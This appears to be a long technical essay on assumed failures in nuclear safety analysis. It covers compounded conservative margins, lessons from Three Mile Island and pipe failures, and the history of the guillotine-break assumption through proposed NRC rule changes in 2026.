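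Engineers can easily count an unlabelled margin twice. Suppose a company assumes a leak of 100 litres when it expects no more than 60. It later discovers a worn seal that could add 20 litres, and argues that the margin covers it. It makes the same argument for a valve that could add 15 litres and a joint that could add 10. Each addition fits within the 40-litre margin by itself, but together they could bring the leak to 105 litres. The Forum warns that companies do sometimes cite the same conservatism for successive surprises until they have used it all up. A label should therefore give the size of the margin as well as the reason for it, and engineers should update the label whenever they rely on the margin.

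In the Yucca Mountain rules, the NRC tells the Department of Energy that it "must make the following assumptions" and lists them. But anyone who later quotes the calculated dose without these assumptions can still mistake it for a prediction.

### Whether anyone is still looking for causes

Engineers who assume one failure must still study the failures they understand. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy must also assess natural events with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years, unless leaving them out would make no significant difference to the results. It must analyse how the waste packages decay to determine when the assumed drilling could take place. The NRC also requires lasting monuments to warn people away, even though the scenario assumes that a crew drills there.

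Engineers also need to know when to abandon an assumption. The Safety Case Forum describes an author who knew that a facility had experienced two fires in ten years. The author argued that the company had dealt with the causes of those fires, and then assumed one fire in 10,000 years. That rate is 2,000 times lower than the record suggests, and it ignores other possible causes of fire. If the author had written down beforehand that any fire would require the figure to be reconsidered, the two fires would have been harder to dismiss.

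Engineers who assume a failure can say in advance what evidence would contradict the assumption, such as an event that is more frequent or more severe than they assumed. The list will always be incomplete, because nobody can say in advance what an unknown cause will look like. At Yucca Mountain, the EPA chose a simplified scenario with a single water well, partly because the area has few known resources. The discovery of a valuable ore there would undermine that choice. ONR expects companies to review their safety cases regularly and to support research where uncertainty about severe accidents has a significant effect on the risk. Stating the evidence in advance would give reviewers something definite to check.

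### How much pessimism regulators want

The IAEA describes four ways to combine pessimistic and realistic assumptions in deterministic analysis:

| Approach | Computer model | Which equipment works | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with some pessimistic |
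| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

The agency now suggests the fully conservative approach only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Pessimistic models can hide important effects, and pessimistic choices can cancel each other out. Better experiments and computers have let analysts replace many of these models with realistic ones. But in the first three approaches, analysts still assume that some of the required equipment won't work. This makes sense because a better model of boiling water doesn't show which pump will fail in an emergency.

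ONR doesn't prescribe a particular combination. In the 2026 draft, it expects companies to make assumptions conservative enough to offset uncertainty and give the confidence they need, and to consider how these assumptions add up across the design and the analysis. Companies can relax the assumptions for rarer accidents, and can use best estimates for sequences they expect about once in 10 million years. The draft also allows stipulation when nobody can work out how often a hazard occurs. The company may then define a "surrogate maximum credible event" and design for that, provided it justifies the choice.

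The Safety Case Forum has a more specific rule for calculating doses. It recommends using pessimistic values for typically two inputs, each set at about the level that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, and average values for the rest. If a calculation multiplies three inputs that are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the result is 1,000 times worse. If three independent inputs are each set at the 5 per cent level, the true values will all be that bad only once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

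That advice is sensible for numbers that vary in a known way, but it doesn't help with the Yucca Mountain borehole, because nobody has a distribution of future drilling from which to choose a percentile.

### Ignorance that looks like rigour

The most serious objection to stipulation is that it can make a poorly informed analysis look rigorous. The Department of Energy could report the dose from its assumed borehole to three decimal places without knowing anything about future drilling. Engineers may also choose, perhaps without realising it, a failure they already expect their plant to survive.

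Macleod and Thompson, who were both ONR inspectors, cite a warning from Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases tended to argue that something was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and he called them "self-fulfilling prophesies".

However, a detailed analysis can also hide ignorance. Macleod and Thompson report that the heaviest daily rainfall expected once in 100 years in the north of Scotland is about 70 mm based on historical records and about 90 mm based on a set of climate projections. Nuclear designers need the figure for once in 10,000 years, but they usually have at most a century of data, and a tiny change in the fitted line can make a large difference when it is extended that far. Macleod and Thompson therefore recommend assuming that a flood will happen and providing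 several layers of protection. Engineers still have to choose how deep the water will be, but they no longer have to rely on an uncertain estimate of how often floods will occur.

They make a similar argument about the large steam turbines at power stations, which can burst like the discs in jet engines. A disc fractured at Hinkley Point A in England in 1969. At Vandellòs in Spain in 1989, a turbine threw out 36 blades and started a fire, and the reactor never ran again. A company could multiply the small chance of such a failure by the small chance that a fragment hits the building with the emergency generators, and conclude that the risk is negligible. If it assumes the failure instead, as aircraft designers do, it can see that the generators are in the path of the fragments.

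This is a good reply as long as the plant could fail the test. Under the 2001 rules, the Yucca Mountain repository could not fail the drilling test if, for more than 10,000 years, its packages stayed strong enough for drillers to notice them. The Department of Energy would still have had to calculate a dose, but no limit would have applied to it.

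## Where assumed failures lose their value

An assumed failure can mislead people when the test is too severe, concerns the wrong accident, or is one the plant cannot fail. Part of the problem is inherent in the method, because engineers who assume a failure learn nothing about how likely it is, and they always assume that some of the plant's protection still works. But people have also misused reasonable assumptions, and a reviewer has a better chance of catching those mistakes.

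### Margins that multiply

Engineers who assume a release still have to calculate the dose. The Safety Case Forum lists twelve elements in the calculation for people outside a site, including how much material is present, how much becomes airborne, the weather and how fast people breathe. Many of the usual values are conservative, and for most of these the margin is hard to quantify.

To see how extreme the thousandfold overestimate from three tenfold margins is, suppose the three inputs are independent and each is log-normally distributed (its logarithm follows a bell curve). Suppose also that each input's 95th percentile, the value it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, is ten times its median.

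On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The standard deviation of each logarithm is therefore

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40

Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms. The variances add too, so the standard deviation for the product is √3 × 1.40 = 2.42, and the product's own 95th percentile is

e^(1.645 × 2.42) = 10^√3, or about 54 times its median.

An analyst who sets all three inputs at their 95th percentiles gets an output 1,000 times the median, which is more than 18 times the output's actual 95th percentile. The true value would exceed the analyst's figure in about 0.2 per cent of cases, or one in 460. That happens more often than all three inputs exceeding their own 95th percentiles together, because one very high input can make up for two moderate ones.

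The gap widens quickly as analysts add inputs of the same kind:

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Analyst's result, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the true value is higher than the analyst's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 170 | 1 in 8,500 |

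Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the general effect in which multiplying independent inputs, each set at the same upper percentile, gives a result at a higher percentile. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, writes that experts often don't sense how fast the results become extreme, and proposes using the mean of each uncertain input rather than an upper percentile. The mean of a log-normal quantity is already higher than its median, because a few very large values pull it up.

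In the example, each mean is about 2.7 times the median. Multiplying the three means gives 19 times the median, which the true value would exceed about one time in nine. Using the 95th percentile for one input and the mean for the other two gives 71, reasonably close to the correct 54. The Safety Case Forum's rule of two pessimistic inputs gives 266, which is about five times too high for three inputs this uncertain.

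Multiplied margins also distort comparisons. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, considers the common assumption that someone lives at the boundary of a chemical plant, always downwind. Suppose this gives a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 at a plant with no close neighbours, and 1 in 100,000 at a plant where someone does live at the boundary. The first plant looks ten times worse, although its figure is much less believable.

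Finkel nevertheless defends conservatism. Many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail, so a figure that looks exaggerated may be closer to the average than a "typical" one. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five had more than that. Critics may also assume a margin that isn't there. The US Environmental Protection Agency lowered its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 9, but other government researchers found that the agency might have had to raise it by a factor of 1.5 to keep a true 95th percentile estimate.

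Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, distinguishes prudence from misestimation. Allowing extra time to catch a plane is prudent, because it reflects a judgement that arriving ten minutes late is worse than arriving ten minutes early. The analyst with three inputs misestimated, intending to accept a 1 in 20 chance of being too low but unknowingly accepting 1 in 460. The National Research Council's *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, a reply in the same volume, favours the best available science and central estimates over conservative value judgements. Finkel answers that a central estimate also contains a value judgement, since it treats errors in the two directions as about equally bad. He seems right, and if analysts published the whole range of uncertainty, as he suggests, decision-makers could choose the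 margin openly.

The calculation above also assumes that the three inputs are independent. If a fierce fire released more material, broke it into finer particles and ruined the filters, all three would rise together. In the extreme case where they always rose together, 1,000 would be the correct 95th percentile.

A reviewer can detect multiplied margins by asking for a best-estimate calculation beside the conservative one. One British company that routinely produced both found that its worst-case internal doses were around 200 times its best estimates. When it reviewed the assumptions, it concluded that even the best estimates were suitably conservative. Another sign is a calculated dose above 2 sieverts from a material generally considered low-hazard, though this may simply be an arithmetical error. Analysts who have worked out the failure mechanism in detail can multiply margins in the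 same way, so the problem is not limited to stipulated failures.

### Questions that had an answer

Assessors assumed that a store of self-heating packages would overheat, so they planned for another fan and a generator. Even with the extra equipment, the risk they calculated was uncomfortably high. A fuller heat analysis later ruled out a release.

Specialists may say they can't prove a release is impossible because the packages really could release material, or only because little work has been done on them. Here the reason was mostly a lack of work. For instance, the specialists had let the calculated temperature rise until it levelled off because that was easier to model. The Safety Case Forum partly blames deadlines and a way of working in which one department sends another a question without explaining what depends on the answer. It adds that the expert on heat loss may not be the right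 person to ask about the temperature of release.

The Forum describes another case in which engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp. They installed an interlock, a device that would keep the door to the area shut when it detected too much gamma radiation. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the radiation was too weak to trip it or to be a real concern for the operators. Someone could presumably have measured the radiation near the fuel before the company bought the interlock.

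People sometimes act as if they don't believe an assumption. At an old building, engineers declined to confirm that the roof would stay up if the ventilation system drew too much air out from under it. Yet the company didn't limit how many people could work on the roof. The building also had known leaks, which would have kept the pressure difference small. Either the assumption that the roof would collapse was too pessimistic or the workers were in danger, and a reviewer who noticed the contradiction could have asked which was true.

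In other cases, only the pessimistic assumption is defensible. The Forum describes a store of old waste drums with very few records. A sample from one leaking drum contained uranium but no plutonium, yet a radiation monitor had indicated significant plutonium in every drum, including that one. The monitor may have been registering uranium as plutonium, since it had difficulty screening out a common form of uranium. The difference matters because a gram of plutonium inside the body is about as harmful as a million grams of uranium.

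Workers would have to move the other drums across the site to sample them, which has its own risks. The Forum thinks the company may reasonably treat the leaking drum as uranium but would probably have to assume the rest contain plutonium, even though this makes the safety case harder. Unlike with the store, the company knows why it can't easily get the answer. A reviewer can therefore ask what anyone did to settle the question, how long they spent on it, and what a better answer would cost. If the specialists spent an afternoon on it and the proposed precaution costs millions, they should probably investigate further.

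### Protection that brings its own hazards

At one plant that processed radioactive liquid, designers gave a tank four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid it might receive. They apparently gave little or no thought to overcooling, which they considered a matter for the operators. When the plant started up, the liquid got too cold, so the operators took two coils out of use and ran the other two at low flow.

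The company also had a written procedure for returning a disused coil to service. But a coil left idle in the tank could develop a leak and fill with radioactive liquid. If someone then followed the procedure, the liquid would flow along the pipe, past the shielding, and into an area where people worked. The company found the problem in a periodic safety review and withdrew the procedure before anything happened.

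The designers had used a pessimistic figure for heat rather than stipulating a failure, but engineers who assume that a cooling system fails can make the same mistake when they add a spare. They can use the assumption to work out what the spare must do in an emergency, but not what it will do during the rest of the plant's life, when it may leak, start by accident or need maintenance in a radioactive area. A reviewer should check that the safety case covers too much cooling as well as too little, and how to retire equipment as well as how to use it.

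Precautions can also prolong an existing danger. The Safety Case Forum warns that an overcomplicated safety case may delay the dismantling of a hazardous plant. In another example, a company planned a security improvement at a store around the package with the highest radiation level, and so thought it needed a robot to move the packages. But workers handle many packages, so their total dose depends mainly on the average radiation level. After looking at the whole range, the company showed that people could move the packages safely by hand, and it improved security significantly sooner than it could have with a robot.

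The habit of assuming that one safeguard fails and providing another may transfer badly between industries. In *A Strategy for Chemotoxic Safety on a Nuclear Licensed Site* (2020), the engineers Boland, Johnson and Griffin discuss a low-pressure gas pipe entering a building. They write that the nuclear method used at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England where they work, could call for a fully welded pipe and a system to shut off the gas if the ventilation fails. To be reliable enough, that system would need two independent instruments, each with its own controls and power supply. Yet the gas is at only 37 millibars, about 4 per cent of atmospheric pressure, and ordinary good practice suggests that standard pipe fittings would be adequate.

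Boland and colleagues accept that a complicated solution may be necessary if a leak would have severe consequences. They object that engineers who begin from an unprotected failure may invent such a solution for a problem that the chemical industry solved long ago. Stipulation is a better starting point for unusual nuclear processes, where there is less established practice to copy.

### The large pipe break and Three Mile Island

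In the 1970s, American regulators concentrated on large breaks in the pipes that carry a reactor's cooling water. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a much smaller opening. A relief valve opened correctly when the pressure rose, but then failed to close. The valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

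Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. But the operators were watching the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there could be high while the core was running short of water. The operators had learned to keep the tank from filling completely, and they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

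Much of the core was then out of water for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks. A large break loses water faster than a small leak, but it doesn't bound the risk of operator error. It empties the system so quickly that operators have little reason to think the system is too full, whereas the small leak at Three Mile Island gave them hours in which to misread the instruments and turn the pumps down.

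Hydrogen is a clearer example. Very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can burn. When the company applied for the plant's licence, it stated, and the NRC agreed, that hydrogen would not reach a significant concentration in the containment building until weeks after a large break. In 1979, the smaller leak produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch, almost twice atmospheric pressure. The bounding condition, harm(S) ≥ harm(c), therefore did not hold for hydrogen.

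Engineers already had good reasons to worry about small leaks. WASH-1400, a major government study of reactor accidents, had found that leaks of about this size were much more likely than the large breaks in the design basis and could have the same consequences. From the study's figures, the President's Commission concluded that such an accident should have been expected within the roughly 400 combined years that American reactors had operated.

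A similar accident had nearly happened in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they closed a second valve behind the stuck one after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that at full power, the incident could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company also identified the danger more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody gave clear instructions to the companies that ran the plants.

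Thomas Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, stresses in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers had known about, analysed and predicted this type of accident. If so, they had a method for finding it, and the problem was that its discovery didn't change the training or the licensing reviews. GAO, Congress's auditor, supports this view in *Three Mile Island* (1980), its review of eight investigations. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but had considered most of them unimportant given its licensing strategy.

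The assumption of a large break was one of several causes of the accident. The investigators also blamed faulty equipment, poor training, bad procedures and a confusing control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Preparing for a large break also had some benefit, because designers had given the reactor a strong containment building with such a break in mind, and the building withstood the hydrogen burn. Days later, water in the building held 10.6 million curies of radioactive iodine, while the President's Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies had escaped to the environment.

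Analysts could have studied the small break without abandoning the large one. Neglecting the small break was mainly a fault in how they used stipulation, but stipulation made it easier, because an assumed accident has no stated frequency to show that people are spending their time on a rare event. A reviewer can compare the accidents in the safety case with the incidents that plants have reported. If a recurring kind of incident appears in the case only as covered by a bigger accident, the reviewer should ask whether the two would look the same to the operators and damage the same things.

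### Protection that nobody put in doubt

Engineers who assume one failure still have to assume that other parts work, and those may be the parts they should doubt. For example, when NRC staff assumed that the fuel baskets in a fallen cask had failed, they had to rely on the canister around the baskets.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC concentrated its design reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open in the accident didn't have this label, because operators could shut a second valve, the block valve, behind it. The block valve didn't have the label either, because the relief valve was in front of it. The President's Commission pointed out that equipment without the label didn't need to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or be testable. Each valve escaped scrutiny because somebody assumed that the other would work. A reviewer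 could have found this circular reasoning by assuming that the relief valve stuck open and asking how the operators would know to close the block valve.

The plant's filters had a similar weakness. The charcoal filters in two of its buildings caught less radioactive iodine than intended, apparently because improper use before the accident had exhausted some of their capacity. The NRC had waived the required test of the filters in one building and required none in the other. Analysts who assume a severe release often also assume that the filters work as designed, as the NRC allows in the hypothetical accident for small research reactors. They would then miss the spent charcoal no matter how much fuel they assumed had failed.

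Analysts assume that some things still work after a failure without recording the assumption. The Safety Case Forum warns that people modelling an accident that has never happened may take for granted that the control room is still habitable, because they assume someone will act from there. A reviewer can expose these assumptions by listing everything in the safety case that must still work after the assumed failure. Any item not supported by a test, an inspection or an analysis is a weak point.

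This limitation is inherent to stipulation. Careful engineers can assume more failures, but they can't assume that every barrier fails, so they eventually need evidence that a particular barrier will hold.

Cliff edges are harder to deal with, because an assumed failure tests only one level of severity. The Forum gives the example of a tsunami slightly higher than the wall that designers built to stop it. Suppose the sea stands 20 cm above the top of a wall along a 100 m stretch. By the standard formula for water flowing over a broad barrier, the flow is roughly

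1.7 × 0.2^1.5 × 100 = 15 cubic metres a second, or about 55,000 an hour.

That is nearly twice the flow that overwhelmed the staff at Le Blayais. If the designers had assumed a sea level 1 cm below the top of the wall, they would have calculated no flow over it and learned nothing about the flow that another 21 cm could cause.

Assuming a cliff edge everywhere would be the wrong response. The Forum criticises analysts who suppose that any earthquake larger than the design-basis earthquake must flatten the building. A slightly larger earthquake is more likely to cause somewhat more damage, although a company that relies on this has to justify it. A reviewer can ask the company to repeat the calculation with the assumed event 10 or 20 per cent worse. If the result worsens sharply, the company needs to know how the barrier fails, and assuming a still larger flood or earthquake will not explain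 that.

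## Replacing an assumed failure with analysis

For more than fifty years, American reactor designers have had to assume that a reactor's largest coolant pipe can instantly break in two. Engineers have since learned much about how these pipes fail, and regulators have dropped the assumption from one part of the design but kept it in others. In July 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing it much further.

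### What the assumed break was for

Engineers call this event a double-ended guillotine break because the pipe separates completely and water escapes from both ends. In a pressurised water reactor, the main coolant pipes are about 30 inches (76 cm) across and carry water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure.

When the Atomic Energy Commission wrote its emergency cooling rules in the early 1970s, it had little operating experience to rely on, and fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow, was still developing. The Commission reasoned that a plant that could withstand the instant rupture of its largest pipe could withstand any realistic pipe failure, according to *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, an Idaho National Laboratory study by Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026).

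Designers used the break to set several requirements. The loss of water determined how much the emergency pumps and tanks had to deliver, and how soon. The escaping steam determined the pressure the containment building had to withstand, and the heat and moisture the electrical equipment inside it had to survive.

The break also exerts a large force on the pipe. A 76 cm pipe has a cross-section of about 0.46 square metres, so at full pressure the initial thrust on a broken end is roughly 7 million newtons, the weight of about 700 tonnes. A pipe pushed that hard would whip around and could smash other equipment. Designers therefore added heavy steel restraints to hold the pipes, and shields to block the jets of water.

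### Loads nobody had designed for

In 1975 the company building the North Anna plant in Virginia told the NRC about a force that the designers had missed. If the pipe broke right beside the reactor vessel, pressure would build on one side of the vessel first and push it sideways, and its supports might not hold. Other pressurised water reactors had the same problem, and strengthening the supports of a finished plant would mean working in a cramped, radioactive space.

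Some companies proposed alternatives to a full analysis of these loads. The NRC replied in 1978 that the event's low probability justified running the plants for a short period, but that long-term operation required a detailed assessment of the risk. The distinction was reasonable because the low probability was still mostly a judgement.

The reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and a group of plant owners then used fracture mechanics to argue that the pipe would not break in this way. The NRC accepted the argument for their main coolant pipes in 1984.

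### How leak-before-break works

The argument is known as leak-before-break. Its aim is to show that a crack would leak enough for operators to notice, and shut the reactor down, long before the pipe could break. The NRC's version has four steps:

1. Engineers exclude pipes that are prone to problems the method can't handle, such as corrosion, fatigue or water hammer (a sudden pressure surge).
2. They assume a crack right through the wall, in the place with the worst combination of stress and material strength. It must be large enough to leak at ten times the rate that the plant's instruments can detect.
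3. They calculate how long a crack would have to be to become unstable under normal loads plus a severe earthquake. This critical length must be at least twice the length of the assumed crack.
4. They check that the assumed crack would remain stable even if those loads were about 1.4 times larger.

Suppose the instruments can detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute. The engineers assume a crack that leaks 10 gallons a minute and calculate that it would be 7 inches long. The pipe is about 94 inches around, so the crack covers 7 per cent of the circumference. The pipe passes the third step if a crack would have to be at least 14 inches long to become unstable.

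The engineers still stipulate the crack, but it is a much smaller defect than a complete break, and they analyse what happens next.

Their confidence comes mainly from the steel. Reactor coolant pipes are made of ductile metal, which stretches and tears instead of shattering. According to Weaver and colleagues, a crack in such a pipe tends to open gradually into the shape of a fish's mouth. They report that corrosion cracks in the stainless steels used for these pipes grow at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ mm a second, or about 0.03 to 0.3 mm a year. At those rates, a crack would take about 30 to 300 years to grow by 10 mm.

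### The 1987 rule change

In 1986 the NRC changed General Design Criterion 4, its rule on protecting equipment from the effects of accidents, to let companies use leak-before-break analysis for the main pipes of pressurised water reactors. In 1987 it extended the option to other high-pressure pipes in all water-cooled reactors. Companies that could show the probability of a rupture was "extremely low" no longer had to design for its dynamic effects, such as whipping pipes and jets. *Summary and Issue Identification for CRGR Agenda Item* (Conran, 1987), a memo for the committee that reviewed new NRC requirements, says the phrase was intended to mean about one in a million per reactor-year.

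The NRC staff argued that removing the restraints would make plants safer as well as cheaper. A badly aligned restraint can press on a pipe as it heats and expands, which makes a rupture more likely. Restraints also get in the way of inspectors, who receive more radiation because the work takes longer. The staff estimated that the change would save $186 million across 85 pressurised water reactors and spare their workers a combined dose of 34,000 rem (340 sieverts). It would save about $100 million for each new plant.

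The staff judged any harm to be insignificant without calculating the effect on public risk. Their cost-benefit study covered only the main pipes of pressurised water reactors and the recirculation pipes of boiling water reactors, although the new rule would apply much more widely. Conran noted that the committee had already questioned whether the study was an adequate basis for the rule.

### One break, two treatments

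After 1987, a company could leave out pipe restraints on the grounds that a guillotine break was too unlikely, but it still had to design its emergency cooling and containment for the same break. The NRC acknowledged the inconsistency and asked for public comments on it in 1988, but kept the requirement.

This is incoherent as a statement about probability, because the pipe can't be more likely to break when someone is sizing a pump than when someone is designing a restraint. It makes more sense as a comparison of the two kinds of protection. A restraint is useful only if a particular pipe breaks in a particular place. Emergency pumps can replace lost water whether it escapes through a broken pipe, several smaller pipes that fail together, or a badly bolted access cover, so their usefulness depends much less on what caused the leak.

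This defence supports assuming a large hole, but not necessarily an instant double-ended rupture. Weaver and colleagues point out that the emergency cooling rule never explicitly justifies using that rupture as the upper limit. Assuming that the hole opens instantly also has drawbacks. For example, it affects how quickly the emergency diesel generators must start. If the purpose is to cover unknown causes, regulators could choose a different size and a slower opening.

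Germany made a similar compromise. In 1981 its reactor safety commission stopped requiring designers to consider guillotine breaks when they calculated reaction and jet forces, and had them assume an opening of 10 per cent of the pipe's cross-section instead. Designers still had to size the emergency cooling for the full break, so the German experience mainly supports the step that the United States took in 1987. Weaver and colleagues, however, present the German rule as a comprehensive alternative to the guillotine break.

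The large break has also provided a margin against problems that nobody knew about. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel could crumble during a loss of coolant and collect in swollen parts of its cladding, making them hotter. The NRC found that the pessimistic assumptions in its standard calculation, which were chosen before this problem was known, more than made up for the extra heat.

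### No breaks in 20,000 reactor-years

Weaver and colleagues now want the NRC to remove the guillotine break from the design basis by changing its rules, instead of considering exemptions case by case. They found no record of such a break in any commercial reactor's coolant system in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation at 647 reactors. They estimate that protecting against it costs hundreds of millions of dollars over each plant's life.

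They also argue that the frequency is far below 0.00001 a year (once in 100,000 years), a level often used to decide which events belong in the design basis. The operating record can't establish this by itself. If breaks happen at a constant average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a record with no breaks would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

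e^(−20,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 20,000 = 0.00015 a year.

The record is therefore consistent with a rate as high as one break in about 6,700 reactor-years, which is 15 times the threshold. Lowering that limit to 0.00001 per reactor-year would require 300,000 reactor-years without a break, which would take more than 600 more years with a little over 400 reactors running. The Oak Ridge engineers used the same arithmetic for their fuel particles, but they could test more particles to get a lower limit.

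The calculation also treats all reactors as alike, although the 20,000 reactor-years include 1,668 from the United Kingdom, mostly from gas-cooled rather than water-cooled reactors. Leaving out the British years hardly changes the limit. Ageing could matter more, because the record contains few years of operation at plants more than 50 years old, and some American plants may run for 80 years.

The record is more useful as evidence about how pipes fail. One international database contains more than 5,100 failures and defects from about 12,500 reactor-years. Engineers can learn from these cases where cracks start, how fast they grow and whether they leak first, then use a model to estimate how often a crack would lead to a large break. Most of the reduction from 0.00015 to below 0.00001 has to come from this kind of knowledge.

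### How far to trust the models

Calculations for the NRC put the frequency of a guillotine break caused directly by a growing crack at between one in a trillion and one in ten trillion per reactor-year. Weaver and colleagues report estimates of up to one in a million per year for breaks caused by earthquakes, including cases in which a heavy component's support collapses and tears the pipe. This is still below the threshold, but it is a million times higher than the crack estimate, so a more precise crack model would barely improve the estimate of the total frequency.

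The chance that a model is missing something also matters more than such tiny numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that engineers have overlooked a mechanism that breaks a main pipe once in 10,000 reactor-years. It would add

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 a year,

which is 100,000 times the one-in-a-trillion estimate. Engineers can't easily rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance of this kind, because pipes have already surprised them several times.

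In December 1986, an 18-inch pipe ruptured at the Surry plant in Virginia, killing four workers. It carried feedwater for the steam generators, not reactor coolant. Flowing water had worn its wall from 0.5 inches to as little as 0.05 inches. As Weaver and colleagues stress, the thinning was slow and inspectors could have detected it, but the final rupture was sudden. A pipe that has thinned over a wide area can burst without leaking first, whereas a crack may leak through a small opening while the rest of the pipe stays strong.

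The Surry accident happened while the NRC was preparing to extend leak-before-break to more pipes. Seven months later, Conran suggested that the review committee ask how the staff were accounting for its lessons. Leak-before-break deals with wall thinning by excluding pipes that are prone to it. This works only if engineers know which pipes those are.

Inspections can also miss a known mechanism. In 2004, 18 years after Surry, a 22-inch pipe burst at the Mihama plant in Japan and killed five workers. The pipe's wall had thinned from 10 mm to 1.4 mm over 28 years without an adequate inspection.

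Both pipes were made of carbon steel, and Weaver and colleagues reasonably argue that the tougher, more corrosion-resistant metals in the reactor coolant system behave differently. But those metals have also cracked unexpectedly. In 2000, workers at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the coolant, near a weld in one of the main coolant pipes. A corrosion crack had gone through the weld. The crack ran along the pipe, so it couldn't have cut the pipe in two, and the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to identify.

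In late 2021, the French company EDF began to find stress corrosion cracking at several plants, in stainless steel pipes connected to the reactors' main coolant systems. In this kind of cracking, stress and water chemistry together make a crack grow. In 2023, EDF found a crack at the Penly plant that was 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick and extended about a quarter of the way around the pipe. The reactor had started up in 1990, so the crack must have grown by an average of about 0.7 mm a year, unless part of it was there from the beginning. That is more than twice the highest rate Weaver and colleagues give for this kind of steel. Workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which probably left unusually high stresses in it.

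Weaver and colleagues say the French experience further validates leak-before-break, because inspectors found the cracks before any pipe failed. The experience is better evidence for inspection than for leak-before-break, because the cracks had not leaked and leak-before-break is not supposed to cover pipes prone to stress corrosion.

None of these cases involved a broken main coolant pipe, and all developed over years. They support the claim that a main pipe is very unlikely to break without an earlier sign of trouble, but not a figure of one in a trillion. They also show that even a much less extreme figure depends on people continuing to inspect the right welds.

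### Where the American rules stand

In November 2025 the NRC asked for comments on NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025), which would let its staff treat some break locations as beyond the design basis. Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025), an article by a law firm, describes the existing approach as "non-mechanistic", because companies must assume the most severe loss of coolant whatever they have done to prevent it. Under the draft, the staff could consider whether:

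- the design reduces the risk through both prevention and mitigation;
- the design and the operating programmes make a failure at that location highly unlikely;
- a realistic analysis shows that the consequences of a break there would be acceptable.

A company that satisfied the staff wouldn't need a formal exemption. It could also disregard the break when meeting other requirements, including those for electrical equipment that must survive an accident. Weaver and colleagues welcomed the NRC's effort but wanted a permanent rule.

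On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed an optional new set of emergency cooling requirements as part of a much larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The requirements would divide pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Smaller breaks would stay in the design basis and larger ones would move outside it, but the plant would still have to cope with every break up to a full guillotine break.

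| | Breaks up to the transition size | Larger breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Must show a high probability of success, generally 95 per cent | Best estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty |
| Worst single failure | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Loss of outside power | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Equipment that counts | Safety-grade only | Other equipment too, if available |

To find the dividing line, the NRC had asked a panel of experts in the 2000s how often pipes of different sizes would break. For pressurised water reactors, their cautious estimates put the hole expected once in 100,000 years at between 6 and 10 inches across. The NRC then raised the dividing line to the inside diameter of the largest pipe connected to the main coolant pipes, typically 10 to 11 inches. A guillotine break opens both ends of a 30-inch pipe, so its area is about 14 to 18 times that of a hole at the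 new limit.

The staff have checked whether these estimates still hold. They used newer fracture models to simulate pipes up to 80 years old, consulted experts again, including two from the original panel, and compared operating experience before and after 2005. The checks supported the original estimates. But the estimates describe representative plants and aren't an upper bound, so each company would have to show that they apply to its own plant, including its earthquake risk.

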